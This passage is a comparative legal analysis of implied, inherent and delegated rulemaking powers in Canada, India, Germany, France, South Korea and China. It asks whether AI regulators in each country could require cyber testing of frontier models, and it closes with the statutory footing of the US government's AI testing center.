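Canada's leading case on implied power is *ATCO Gas and Pipelines Ltd. v. Alberta (Energy and Utilities Board)* (2006). A gas company selling land and buildings in Calgary needed the approval of Alberta's energy board, which could attach any conditions it considered "necessary in the public interest". The board approved the sale but ordered that about two thirds of the profit go towards keeping customers' bills down. The Supreme Court of Canada held, by four judges to three, that the board had no power to make that order.

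The majority said that an agency can have implied power only when exercising it is a "practical necessity" for achieving the statute's objects. It adopted five conditions from an earlier decision of Ontario's energy board:

- The agency needs the power to achieve the objects of the act and fulfil its mandate.
- The act does not grant the power expressly.
- The mandate is broad enough to suggest that the legislature meant to include the power.
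- The agency has not already dealt with the matter by using its express powers.
- The legislature did not consider granting the power and decide against it.

The Alberta board failed because it could have protected customers in other ways, such as refusing the sale or telling the company to reinvest some of the money. The majority also refused to read broad words as allowing the board to take private property. Justice Binnie, writing for the three dissenters, thought the public-interest wording expressly gave the board the power, and that the board was better placed than a court to decide what was necessary.

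Woolley, in *"Practical Necessity" or "Highly Sophisticated Opportunism"?*, observes that on the majority's reading the conditions clause adds essentially nothing to the implied powers that any regulator has. That reading is hard to reconcile with the legislature's decision to write the clause. Daly, in *Against ATCO*, criticises the test itself, arguing that the second condition is redundant, since nobody needs to imply an express power, and that the fourth mostly repeats the first. He also thinks necessity is too strict, and prefers the British test of whether a power is reasonably incidental. He thinks it would be better still for courts to drop the distinction between express and implied powers and simply interpret the statute.

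Daly is probably right that the list adds little to ordinary interpretation. The majority's concern about property is more persuasive and would matter for AI. Suppose a Canadian agency could approve the release of frontier models subject to any conditions in the public interest. It could probably require a cyber test, because the result would help it decide whether to approve the model, but it probably could not make the developer pay part of its profits to workers who lost their jobs.

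### How Canadian courts review regulations

Once a Canadian statute does grant rulemaking power, the courts are fairly generous. Roland Auer, a divorced father, challenged the federal guidelines that set child support payments, arguing that they made him pay too large a share and so exceeded the cabinet's power under the Divorce Act. In *Auer v. Auer* (2024), all nine judges of the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the guidelines.

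A Canadian judge now presumes that a regulation is valid, and the challenger has to show that it falls outside every reasonable interpretation of the statute. The judge does not first decide which interpretation is best and then test the regulation against it, which is almost exactly what the US Supreme Court had told American judges to do four months earlier in *Loper Bright*. If a statute let an agency define "dangerous capability" and the phrase had two reasonable meanings, a Canadian agency could usually choose between them, while a US agency would need wording that delegated the choice.

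*Auer* also made it easier to challenge a regulation for conflicting with its statute's purpose. Under a 2013 precedent, such a challenge succeeded only if the regulation was "irrelevant", "extraneous" or "completely unrelated" to that purpose, but the court dropped this threshold. Blake explains in *Judicial review of a regulation* that a regulator can no longer defend a regulation simply as good policy and must show from the statute that it had authority. Daly, one of Auer's lawyers, writes in *Standard of Review of Regulations* (Administrative Law Matters, 2024) that he had expected the court to adopt the new approach and still uphold the guidelines.

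The new approach may soften *ATCO*, in which the majority decided the limits of the board's power for itself. A court today would often ask only whether the agency's view of its power was reasonable. But where a statute gives companies a right to appeal to a court, as Alberta's did, judges decide questions of law without deferring to the agency. An appeal clause could therefore change how far a Canadian AI agency's powers extend in practice.

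### The act that left almost everything to regulations

Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, proposed in June 2022 in a larger privacy bill, relied heavily on regulations. The act would have made companies assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" AI systems, with fines of up to C$10 million or 3% of global revenue for breaches. But the cabinet would have set the criteria for a high-impact system later, by regulation. Regulations would also have set out much of what companies had to do. The government expected the first set to take about two years after the bill passed.

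Judges would probably have upheld this approach. In 2021 the Supreme Court of Canada upheld a carbon-pricing statute that let the cabinet modify parts of the statute. The majority saw no constitutional problem with that delegation, though Justice Suzanne Côté, who later wrote *Auer*, dissented on that point. Under *Auer*, broad wording in a statute gives the cabinet broad authority.

The approach was much less successful politically. Critics objected that members of Parliament could not tell which systems they were voting to regulate, and that the minister responsible for promoting the AI industry would also oversee it. In November 2023 the minister proposed amendments that listed seven classes of high-impact systems, including those used in hiring and health care, and added duties for general-purpose models. The bill was still in committee when the parliamentary session ended in January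 2025, so it lapsed. It would have given the cabinet ample power to require cyber tests, but the grant was so broad that legislators had very little to assess or defend.

### What India's Parliament may not delegate

India has a written constitution, and its courts can strike down acts that delegate too much. In 1951 the Supreme Court of India gave an advisory opinion on laws that let the government extend existing statutes to Delhi and other territories. Its seven judges wrote seven opinions, but later courts have drawn from them the rule that a legislature cannot delegate its "essential legislative functions". The legislature must settle the policy itself but can leave the details to officials.

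The court applied the rule in *Hamdard Dawakhana* (1959). Parliament had banned advertisements for drugs that claimed to treat certain conditions, and let the government add "any other disease or condition" by rules. The court struck down those words because the act gave no criteria for choosing the diseases. An AI act that listed a few dangerous uses and let a ministry add any others it chose would risk being struck down for the same reason. Drafters can easily reduce this risk, since Indian courts often accept a statute's preamble or general scheme as sufficient guidance.

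India's government can do some things without a statute. In 1955 the Supreme Court let the state of Punjab publish its own school textbooks without specific legislation, because private publishers had no legal right to have schools use theirs. The court added that the government would need a law to encroach on private rights. Lord Sumption drew a similar line at coercion.

A general grant does not remove these limits. In 2011 the Supreme Court of India struck down a rule that banned the sale of non-iodised salt for human consumption. Iodine prevents disease, but the government had made the rule under a statute against food adulteration, and ordinary salt is not adulterated. The court left the ban in place for six months so that the government could find another legal basis.

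### The advisory of March 2024

On 1 March 2024, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology issued an advisory that came close to a licensing rule for AI models. According to AZB & Partners' *MeitY Revises AI Advisory, Does Away with Government Permission Requirement* (2024), the ministry told internet platforms to get the government's "explicit permission" before offering Indian users any "under-tested" or "unreliable" model. Platforms also had to label such models and warn users that the answers might be wrong. Internet Governance Project's *Unpacking India's New AI Advisory* (2024) connects the advisory to upcoming national elections and to an answer Google's Gemini had given about Prime Minister Narendra Modi.

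The ministry gave platforms 15 days to comply. Mondaq's *Navigating MeitY's Advisory on Deployment of AI Models* reports a proposal that developers applying for permission might have to demonstrate or stress-test their products. Start-ups objected strongly. Nobody had defined "under-tested", so a cautious company might have thought it needed permission for nearly every new model.

The advisory's legal basis was doubtful. The ministry relied on the "due diligence" that rules made under the Information Technology Act 2000 require of platforms. Section 79 of that act protects online intermediaries from liability for what their users post if they exercise due diligence and follow prescribed guidelines. The section neither forbids releasing an AI model nor provides for permission to release one. A developer whose own model writes the answers might not count as an intermediary. The advisory was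 also not a formal rule, which the government would have had to publish in the official gazette and lay before Parliament.

On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory. Inc42's *IT Ministry Removes Approval Need For New AI Models Rollout* reports that the new version dropped the requirements to get permission and file a compliance report, but still demanded immediate compliance with its remaining terms. JSA's *Revised MeitY Advisory on deployment of AI models* found that the unclear legal basis left doubts about whether even this version was binding.

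*India's Nimble AI Approach* (Nachiappan, 2024) treats the reversal as evidence of the government's agility. But the ministry could withdraw the demand in two weeks partly because it had skipped the steps that would have made the demand law. In the meantime, companies had to guess whether they would lose their legal protection if they ignored it. No court ruled on the advisory.

### The fact-check ruling and the rules of 2026

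A court did decide a challenge later that year to a formal rule based on the same section. In April 2023 the government had amended its rules for intermediaries to let an official unit identify "fake or false or misleading" information about the central government's business. Platforms that kept hosting posts the unit had identified risked losing their protection under section 79. The political comedian Kunal Kamra and several media groups sued in the Bombay High Court.

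Two judges disagreed in January 2024, and a third broke the tie in September by siding with the challengers. The court struck down the rule because it violated the constitutional guarantees of equality and free speech and went beyond the Information Technology Act. The government had followed the formal rulemaking procedure, which it had not done for the AI advisory, but following the procedure could not give it power that the act had not.

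India's government took more care with synthetic media, such as deepfakes. It published draft rules for comment in October 2025 and issued the final rules in February 2026 under its express rulemaking power. Platforms that help users create or share synthetic media must ensure it carries a clear label and, where technically feasible, permanent data about its origin. Large social media companies must ask users whether their posts are synthetic and check the answers. The rules also cut the time for removing content after an official or court order from 36 hours to three.

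The 2024 advisory had demanded labelling, which now has a much stronger legal basis. A platform could still argue that some of the new duties go beyond due diligence, as Kamra argued about fact-checking. But labels concern the content that platforms carry, which is the subject of section 79. A rule requiring developers to test frontier models for cyber capability would have almost nothing to do with that subject, and the government would probably need a new act to impose it.

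## What do Germany, France, South Korea and China require before an agency may make rules?

British, Canadian and Indian judges worked out most of their limits on rulemaking case by case. In Germany, France, South Korea and China, a constitution or statute ranks the kinds of rule and lists who may make each kind. A developer challenging a rule there can first check whether the body that made it is on the list. If it is not, good reasons for the rule will not help. The lists differ a great deal. Germany's leaves out agencies, while France's lets the government make some rules without a statute.

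### Germany's closed list

Under Article 80 of the Basic Law, Germany's 1949 constitution, parliament may pass a statute empowering the federal government, a federal minister or the state governments to make a *Rechtsverordnung*, an executive regulation that binds the public. The statute must fix the "content, purpose and extent" of the power, and the regulation must cite the provision that authorizes it. Durner writes in *Der Erlass von Rechtsverordnungen* that the German executive has no independent power to make regulations.

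Hofer-Dinc (2026), in *Die Rechtsverordnung*, traces this strictness to the Weimar Republic, whose constitution put no limit on how much parliament could delegate. In the early 1930s the president used emergency decrees to bypass parliament, and in 1933 the Enabling Act let Hitler's cabinet make laws by itself. The drafters of the Basic Law wanted to stop a parliament from giving up its lawmaking power again. Regulations are still common, and Hofer-Dinc puts the ratio at about three federal regulations for every federal statute.

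Germany's Federal Constitutional Court uses three overlapping formulas to decide whether a statute authorizing regulations is precise enough. Citizens must be able to foresee from the statute when the executive might use the power and what the regulations might contain. Parliament must itself decide what the regulations may cover, where they stop and what they are for. The statute must also contain a programme for the regulations to carry out. Judges read each clause together with the rest of the act, so broad clauses can pass, but blank authorizations cannot. The more a regulation could restrict fundamental rights, the more precise the statute has to be.

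The court has enforced this against ordinary-looking statutes. In 2016 it struck down a provision of the Beef Labelling Act that let a ministry decide by regulation which breaches of EU labelling rules were crimes, although parliament had set the penalty itself. The court also enforces the requirement to cite a legal basis. In 1999 it voided a regulation on battery hens, mainly because the cages it allowed were too small under the animal welfare statute, but also because the ministry had not cited its full legal basis.

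A related doctrine requires Parliament to settle "essential" matters itself. The research service of the Bundestag, the lower house, explains that Parliament must make the fundamental decisions because it is the only directly elected organ of state. The Kalkar case of 1978 is the best guide to what this means for a dangerous new technology. A man living near the site of a planned fast-breeder reactor challenged its permit. The Atomic Energy Act did not mention fast breeders, and it required only the precautions against damage that "the state of science and technology" made necessary. An appeals court thought that Parliament should have decided whether Germany wanted this kind of reactor.

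The Constitutional Court upheld the act. It agreed that whether to allow nuclear power was an essential decision, but found that Parliament had made it by passing the act and setting up a licensing system. It considered the vague safety standard acceptable, and even desirable, because a fixed one would have gone out of date and protected people less well. This reasoning is close to the argument for letting an AI regulator choose its own tests, and the court was applying one of the strictest written limits on delegation.

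A German statute that merely let the digital ministry make regulations "on the safety of frontier AI" would very probably be invalid, because nobody could foresee from it whether the ministry would ask for a short report or ban a product. A statute that banned the release of frontier models without adequate cyber testing, and required the ministry to specify the tests according to the state of the art, would have a good chance of being valid. However, EU law leaves Germany little room for such a statute, because the AI Act already sets the duties on general-purpose models and puts the Commission in charge of supervising them.

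### Regulators that must not take orders

Article 80 of Germany's Basic Law does not mention agencies, so an agency can make regulations only if a statute allows a minister to delegate the power and the minister does so by regulation. The financial regulator, BaFin, makes many of its rules this way. The minister can take the power back, which suits a constitution designed to keep a politician accountable for every rule.

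EU law, by contrast, sometimes requires countries to leave decisions to an independent regulator. Two energy directives of 2009 told member states to set up these regulators and reserved certain decisions for the regulators, including how to calculate the fees for using electricity and gas networks. Germany gave the job to the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur). But section 24 of Germany's Energy Industry Act also let the federal government issue regulations on network fees, and the government had done so in such detail that in practice the Agency was mostly applying the government's formulas.

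The European Commission sued Germany. According to Chambers' *ECJ lawyer sees EU infringement of German energy market rules*, Advocate General Pitruzzella, who advised the EU's Court of Justice on the case, thought section 24 gave the government powers in an area reserved for the regulator. The Court agreed in *Commission v Germany* (C-718/18), decided on 2 September 2021. White & Case's *European Court of Justice on Independence of German Energy Regulator* stresses that the regulator must be independent of the national legislature as well as the government.

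Germany had argued that its constitution required Parliament, or a minister acting under Article 80, to set the main criteria. Letting an agency set them, it said, would break the link between officials and voters. Germany also cited *Meroni*, the 1958 judgment against giving outside bodies wide discretion. The Court answered that the directives and other EU rules already limited the regulator's choices closely enough, and that its assessments were technical rather than political. It added that democracy allows independent authorities if they must obey the law and answer to the courts, and that a parliament can still have a say in appointing their heads.

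The judgment shifted democratic control from the Bundestag to the EU legislature, which supplied the programme but may not have supplied enough of one. The law firm Becker Büttner Held, quoted in Clean Energy Wire's *European court strengthens independence of German network regulator*, warned of a "super-agency" that would make its own law and then apply it. The firm advises energy companies that stood to lose from lower fees, but calculating fees does involve deciding how much investors may earn and how much households must pay. *C-718/18 Commission v. Germany*, an article in the European Energy and Environmental Law Review, gives the usual case for independence, that it shields regulators from short-term political pressure. Ministers facing an election, for example, have a reason to keep bills down now and leave the network's needs to their successors.

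The ruling left companies unsure which rules would last. On the day of the judgment, the Bundesnetzagentur's president, Jochen Homann, promised to reduce legal uncertainty during the transition (Bundesnetzagentur, 2021). At the end of 2023 Germany amended its energy law to let the Agency set the method for network fees itself, and began to phase out the government's regulations. The Agency acts through determinations, which German courts generally treat as general orders, a form of administrative decision that Article 80 does not cover. According to Hofer-Dinc, a general order deals with a concrete situation and a regulation with an abstract one. A formula that governs every network operator for years looks much more like a regulation, so the determinations seem to fall outside Article 80 largely because they are classified as general orders.

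### The same agency's AI job

The Federal Network Agency is now also Germany's main AI regulator. The *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz*, which implements the EU AI Act, appeared in the official gazette (Bundesgesetzblatt) on 28 July 2026. Section 2 makes the Agency responsible for enforcing the AI Act in Germany unless the statute names another authority. For AI that banks and insurers use in their regulated business, it names BaFin, the financial regulator.

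The Agency's powers are mostly to investigate and give orders. Section 11 refers to the AI Act and to an EU regulation on product safety, under which officials can demand documents, inspect premises and make a company withdraw a product. Section 13(4) is an example of how Article 80 applies. It lets the digital ministry issue regulations on how the Agency runs its "sandbox", a supervised setting where companies try out AI systems before selling them. The ministry can also pass that power to the Agency by regulation. Until it does, the Agency can run the sandbox but cannot write regulations on it.

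Section 10 comes closer to cyber testing. It requires the Agency and Germany's cybersecurity authority to write joint specifications for checking whether high-risk AI systems are secure against attack, but not whether they can attack others. The specifications appear to be instructions for inspectors. Hofer-Dinc explains that internal rules of this kind fall outside Article 80 and do not normally bind outsiders. Companies still have reason to read them before an inspection.

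*Commission v Germany* is a much smaller problem for AI regulation than it was for energy regulation. The AI Act requires national authorities to use their powers independently, but it does not require them to write the industry's rules, so the Agency has no exclusive rulemaking power for a minister to interfere with. Section 4 still creates a three-member chamber inside the Agency to supervise certain AI systems used in sensitive areas such as policing, migration and the courts. The chamber may neither seek nor accept instructions.

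Section 2(7) is harder to reconcile with independence. If the Agency suspects that a federal tax authority is breaking the AI Act, it needs the Finance Ministry's agreement before it can enforce the Act. If they cannot agree in time, the case passes to the ministry, which would then decide whether an authority it oversees had broken the law. Article 70 of the AI Act requires authorities to act "independently, impartially and without bias", so the Commission could reasonably object. The energy case suggests that an appeal to German traditions of ministerial responsibility would not be a sufficient defence.

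### France gives the government power of its own

France's 1958 constitution takes nearly the opposite approach, letting the government make binding rules on some subjects without a statute. Article 34 lists the subjects that require a statute, including civil liberties, crimes and taxes, and Article 37 leaves everything else to the executive. Article 21 gives the Prime Minister the power to make rules, except for certain decrees that the President signs, and makes the Prime Minister responsible for carrying out statutes. The government can therefore issue the decrees needed to carry out an act even if the act doesn't call for any.

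This power predates the constitution. In *Labonne* (1919), a motorist who had lost his driving certificate argued that no statute had allowed the government to require one. The Council of State, France's highest administrative court, held that the head of state could adopt safety measures for the whole country under his own powers. Those powers now belong to the Prime Minister, who used them in March 2020 to order people to stay at home, a week before an emergency statute came into force. If an American president tried to create a driving licence or confine the public without a statute, the order would conflict with *Youngstown*.

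If the Prime Minister created a permanent licensing system for frontier models by decree, the French courts would probably strike it down. *Labonne* offers some support for such a decree, since the driving certificate was a licence that the executive had invented for a dangerous new machine. But in *Daudignac* (1951) the Council of State struck down a mayor's order that street photographers get a permit, because it violated the freedom of trade that statute protected. Article 34 also reserves the basic rules on civil liberties to Parliament, and French courts usually treat serious limits on running a business as a matter for statute. EU law would be a further obstacle. A decree that held back one demonstrably dangerous model for a few weeks might survive as a safety measure.

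### What a French agency may receive

It is harder for French agencies to get rulemaking power because Article 21 of the constitution gives that power to the Prime Minister, so a statute that gives rulemaking power to anyone else takes away part of the Prime Minister's. The Constitutional Council, which reviews statutes, set the limits on such grants in two broadcasting cases.

Decision 86-217 DC (1986) concerned a commission that Parliament had created to oversee radio and television. France's Constitutional Council accepted that a statute may let a state body other than the Prime Minister make rules to implement a law, but only in a defined field and within the framework of statutes and decrees. It would not let the commission's rules take priority over the government's decrees. Decision 88-248 DC (1989) concerned the commission's successor, which Parliament had allowed to make the rules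 on advertising standards and all the rules on sponsorship, corporate messages and similar practices. The Council found this power too broad because a statute may let an agency adopt only measures of "limited scope" in both their field of application and their content.

*Le pouvoir réglementaire* (Brisson, 2020), a set of teaching materials for law students, lists both decisions under the powers of what it aptly calls "secondary" administrative authorities. Parliament also controls whether such bodies exist, because under an organic law, which ranks above ordinary statutes, only a statute can now create an independent authority (Sénat, 2017).

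French agencies can still make useful rules within these limits. France's financial markets regulator writes a long general rulebook, which takes effect once the economy minister approves it. The data protection authority, the CNIL, has an express power to issue binding rules on the processing of biometric data, and in 2019 it used this power to regulate fingerprint and face scanners that control access to workplaces. Parliament could probably give an AI authority an equally narrow power over the method of a cyber test. A power to make "all rules necessary for the safety of AI" would very likely fail. An American court might object that such a clause was too vague to show what Congress wanted, but the French objection would remain even if Parliament's intent were clear.

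French courts also enforce the distinction between rules and advice. In 2020 the Council of State annulled part of the CNIL's guidelines on cookies because they contained a general ban on "cookie walls", which block visitors who refuse tracking from a website. The CNIL could use guidelines to explain the law but not to create a prohibition. French administrative judges must also raise an agency's lack of power on their own initiative, even if the challenger does not.

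### *Jamart* and the head of a department

French ministers, unlike the Prime Minister, have no general rulemaking power, but they do have a small inherent one. In the 1930s, although no statute covered such a ban, the Minister of Pensions barred a doctor named Jamart from the centres that examined disabled veterans, after Jamart had written him letters that the minister considered offensive.

In *Jamart* (1936), the Council of State held that ministers, "like any head of department", may take the measures needed for the proper running of the administration under their authority, even when no statute gives them power to make rules. They may, for example, keep out people who would disrupt the work. But the court ruled for Jamart because his profession required him to enter the centres from which the minister had banned him, and a minister could not impose a personal ban on someone in that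 position except in unusual circumstances.

This is inherent power in the strict sense, but it covers only the running of the department. A French minister could use *Jamart* to forbid officials to paste confidential files into a chatbot, or to make visiting engineers follow security rules in a government testing laboratory. The power affects outsiders only when they deal with the department, so it would not apply to a developer that released a model without ever entering the laboratory. Congress gave American department heads roughly the same authority in the housekeeping statute, 5 U.S.C. 301, and *Chrysler* limited it in the same way.

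### South Korea forbids blanket delegation

South Korea's constitution limits delegation much as Germany's does, but it also grants a general power to carry out statutes. Article 75 lets the president issue decrees on matters that an act has delegated "with the scope specifically defined", and on matters necessary to enforce acts. Article 95 lets the prime minister and ministers issue ordinances when an act or decree delegates the power, or on their own authority. Ministers' public notices rank below decrees and ordinances, and the constitution does not mention them.

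In South Korea, a decree that creates a new duty needs a delegation from an act. Without one, the Supreme Court accepts a decree only if it does no more than spell out what follows from a fair reading of the act, which is the closest Korean law comes to implied power. Where an act does delegate, the Constitutional Court asks whether people could predict the outline of the decree from the act as a whole.

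South Korea's National Assembly must decide some matters itself. In 1999 the Constitutional Court considered a statute that let the board of the public broadcaster KBS set the television licence fee, with a minister's approval. Nearly every household had to pay the fee. The court held that the amount was an essential matter for the National Assembly to decide, so the statute was incompatible with the constitution.

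### What the AI Basic Act leaves to decree

South Korea's AI Basic Act is a test case for how much of an AI law a legislature can leave for later, because companies had to wait for the act's main decree and the ministry's guidelines to learn much of what they had to do. The act and the decree took effect together on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* finds "scant detail" in the act on the scope of its duties or on which companies in the supply chain each duty covers.

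| Question | What the act decides | What it leaves for later |
|---|---|---|
| Which models need safety measures? | Those above a level of total training computation | The level, by presidential decree |
| What must their developers do? | Identify, assess and reduce risks, and monitor safety incidents | The method, by ministerial notice |
| Which uses count as "high-impact"? | A list including several public services and student assessment | Further areas, by presidential decree |
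| Which foreign companies need a local representative? | Those above a size threshold | The threshold, by presidential decree |

The decree sets the computing threshold at 10^26 operations, the same number as in California's SB 53. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) correctly describes it as a cumulative total over training. Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* gives it as operations per second, which would measure a computer's speed rather than the amount of computation used to train a model. The act delegated only the power to set the level of a cumulative total, so a developer could have challenged a decree based on speed as outside the delegation.

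The decree also introduced the label "high-performance AI" for these models. Stimson found the label confusing because the act already has a "high-impact" category and a system can fall into both. The label seems harmless because it adds no duties.

The threshold would probably survive a challenge for blanket delegation. The act specifies what to measure and what follows from exceeding the threshold, so the president only has to set the number. Anyone reading the act could predict that the decree would single out very large models. The argument for having the National Assembly set the number itself is that the number decides whom the law covers, much as the KBS licence fee decided what households paid. But the threshold, unlike a licence fee, can go out of date when engineers find a better algorithm. Korea has given its executive more freedom here than either California, where legislators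 set the number themselves, or the EU, where Parliament and the Council can block a change. The National Assembly can tell the government that a decree conflicts with the act, but it cannot veto the decree.

The open category of high-impact uses is less clearly valid. In CSET's translation, the *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* lets the president add "other areas" with a significant impact on human life, physical safety and basic rights. India's Supreme Court struck down the similar phrase "any other disease" in *Hamdard Dawakhana*. The Korean clause is easier to defend because it states a criterion and follows a list of ten examples, though "basic human rights" could cover many things.

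A decree can determine which companies a requirement covers. Mondaq's *A Closer Look at Korea's Foundational AI Act* reports that the draft decree would have required a foreign provider to have a local representative if it had total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $750 million), AI revenue of at least 10 billion won, or an average of at least a million Korean users a day over three months.

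Much of the technical detail is in notices, which rank below acts and decrees. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes a draft Safety Assurance Notice that combined the computing threshold with further risk-based criteria and set out how developers must assess risks, handle incidents and report. Korea's general statute on regulation allows a notice to impose duties only when an act or decree specifically delegates them and the matter is so technical or minor that this is unavoidable. Choosing a cyber test would fit that description quite well. Because the act already requires developers to assess risks and the minister to publish the method, a notice could probably require a specific cyber test. It could not forbid release until the model passed, because nothing in the act makes release depend on the ministry's consent.

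A developer could challenge such a notice while contesting a penalty. Article 107 of the constitution gives the Supreme Court the final say on whether decrees and other executive rules are lawful, and the Constitutional Court can hear a direct complaint if a rule itself violates someone's basic rights. There may not be a case for some time. Yoo (2025) reported in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* that the ministry had refused to suspend the duties but would suspend fines for a period. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), so a large developer might well find it cheaper to comply or pay than to sue.

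### China's conditions for departmental rules

China's Legislation Law ranks laws passed by the National People's Congress or its Standing Committee just below the constitution. Administrative regulations made by the State Council, China's cabinet, rank next, followed by the rules of individual departments. Article 91, as amended in 2023, limits departmental rules to carrying out laws and the State Council's regulations, decisions and orders. Without a basis in one of those, a department may not reduce anyone's rights, add to anyone's duties or enlarge its own powers.

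On paper this is as strict as anything in Germany, and two other statutes tighten it further. The Administrative Licensing Law bars a department from creating a new licence by rule, though the department may write procedures for an existing one. Under the Administrative Penalties Law and a State Council notice of 2021, where no higher law has set a fine, a rule can create one of at most 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), or 200,000 yuan in some cases involving harm to health or financial safety.

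Most Chinese AI rules come from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The CAC and the office of a Communist Party commission on cyberspace are one organisation with two names, so its legal power to make rules is not obvious. Article 91 of the Legislation Law allows rules from ministries, from certain other State Council bodies with administrative functions and, since 2023, from "institutions provided for by law". That addition strengthens the CAC's position. The CAC can also cite a 2014 State Council notice that put it in charge of online content, and the Cybersecurity Law and the Personal Information Protection Law, which assign it duties by description rather than by name. It remains somewhat uncertain whether a body mainly within the Party's structure fits a list written for state bodies, and a Chinese court is unlikely to settle the question.

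### The 2023 measures on generative AI

The CAC and six other bodies, including the ministries for public security and for industry, issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. Under the Legislation Law, departments are to act jointly when a subject falls within the remit of more than one. Issuing the measures jointly also helped because the ministries' power to make rules was not in doubt, even if someone questioned the CAC's.

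Article 1 of the measures lists the laws they rest on, including the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. Some of the duties clearly carry out those laws, such as those on personal data in training sets, but others are less closely connected to them. For example, the measures require providers to improve the accuracy of what their models write, though none of these laws mentioned generative AI when the CAC wrote the measures. The draft of April 2023 would have created its own fines of up to 100,000 yuan. The final version is more cautious. It mostly refers to penalties in existing laws and does not cover research that a company does not offer to the public.

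The most important duty, in Article 17, requires a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people to go through a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. This is formally a filing, and a departmental rule could not create a licence. In practice, a company waits for its filing to go through before it opens a chatbot to the public. The CAC publishes lists of services that have completed the process, and counted 302 by the end of 2024. Because officials can delay the filing and a company must complete it before launch, it works as a licence. The Licensing Law has therefore changed the terms used more than the way the system works.

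### The 2026 rules on human-like services

Rules on human-like interaction services, meaning AI that imitates a person's character and offers emotional company, took effect on 15 July 2026. The CAC's December 2025 draft went far beyond any statute. It would have made providers remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and required a security assessment once a service had a million registered users.

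For children, the CAC could rely on laws that protect minors online. A compulsory reminder for adults adds a duty, and its basis in a higher law is harder to find. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, mentions AI but mainly declares that the state will support research, improve ethical norms and strengthen safety supervision. In *Comcast*, the D.C. Circuit refused to treat such a declaration of policy as a source of power, but the Chinese authorities appear to treat broad language like this as enough.

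### Who enforces China's limits

Chinese courts have limited power over a rule that exceeds its legal basis. Under the Administrative Litigation Law, a company can sue over an official decision and ask the court to examine the lower-level documents behind it, but not departmental rules. Judges apply laws and administrative regulations but only "refer to" rules, so a judge may decline to apply a rule that conflicts with higher law. The rule stays in force for everyone else.

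In China, officials in Suzhou fined a company for transporting industrial salt without a permit that a provincial rule required. The court refused to apply the rule, because national law had not created a licence for industrial salt and a lower rule could not add one. In 2012 the Supreme People's Court made this a guiding case, which lower courts should follow in similar disputes. A developer fined for launching a model without completing its filing could in theory make the same argument.

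Few AI developers would risk a similar challenge. The salt company faced a local salt bureau, while an AI company would be challenging a national regulator that is backed by a Party commission and whose goodwill the company needs for its next product. The State Council has the power to annul a departmental rule, and it receives each new rule for its records. The limits in Article 91 therefore work mainly as instructions within the executive. They affect how the CAC drafts rules, as the missing fines in the 2023 measures suggest, but a company can seldom use them to avoid a duty.

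If the CAC ordered developers to run cyber tests before a public launch, it would probably cite the Cybersecurity Law and meet no legal resistance. In South Korea, courts could refuse to apply a similar notice. In Germany, the Federal Network Agency would need a statute and a minister's regulation passing the power on to it before it could make such a rule. In France, the agency would need an express power narrow enough to satisfy the Constitutional Council.

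| | Express grant | General grant | Implied or inherent power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Required for every regulation that binds the public; an agency can receive it only through a minister or government | Valid only if the act as a whole fixes content, purpose and extent | None for regulations binding the public; internal rules need no grant |
| France | Required for an agency, and limited in field and content | The Prime Minister has one from the constitution; an agency may not receive one | The Prime Minister may take some safety measures; ministers may run their departments |
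| South Korea | Required for new duties, with a defined scope | The constitution allows decrees that carry out an act without adding duties | A decree may spell out what the act already implies |
| China | Formally required for new duties, in a law or State Council measure | Broad supervisory clauses seem to be enough in practice | Formally none for new duties, but courts cannot annul a departmental rule |

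## What can an AI safety body do without rulemaking power?

The best-known government testers of frontier AI, one in the United States and one in the United Kingdom, have no statute of their own and no power to make rules or issue orders. They ask developers for access to models, publish advice and testing methods, and report their findings to officials and sometimes to the public. Their advice can become binding only if a contract, a court or a law makes it so.

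### The American center

The Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute in 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. It became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in autumn 2026, when Trump told agencies to stop using the term "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allowed.

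Congress funds the Center but has not authorized it by statute. In late November 2026, House Republicans still hoped to pass a bill authorizing it before the new Congress sits on 3 January, the Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported. A Senate bill from February has the same aim, and a House committee unanimously approved another in June. These bills would make the Center more permanent without making it a regulator. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* describes a House draft under which the Center would write voluntary guidelines and standards, and MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center* describes the Senate bill similarly.

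The lack of a statute has made the Center easy to disrupt. Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, and his replacement resigned a few months later. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* said in November that the Center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The Center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Representative Obernolte told a hearing that he thinks it needs closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

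The Center tests models by agreement with their developers. Under early agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, NIST was to receive major new models "prior to and following their public release", as quoted in Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Center also helps to design tests, and with Scale AI it built a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale tried the questions on about 30 frontier models and found that the models usually answered even when they recognised a question as potentially dangerous, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

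The Center used to publish its findings, including a comparison of the Chinese developer DeepSeek's models with leading American ones. In June 2026 the administration reportedly told the Center to stop (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). This was a serious loss for a body that cannot give orders, because a published finding can influence customers, legislators and other regulators even if the developer ignores it.

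### The British institute

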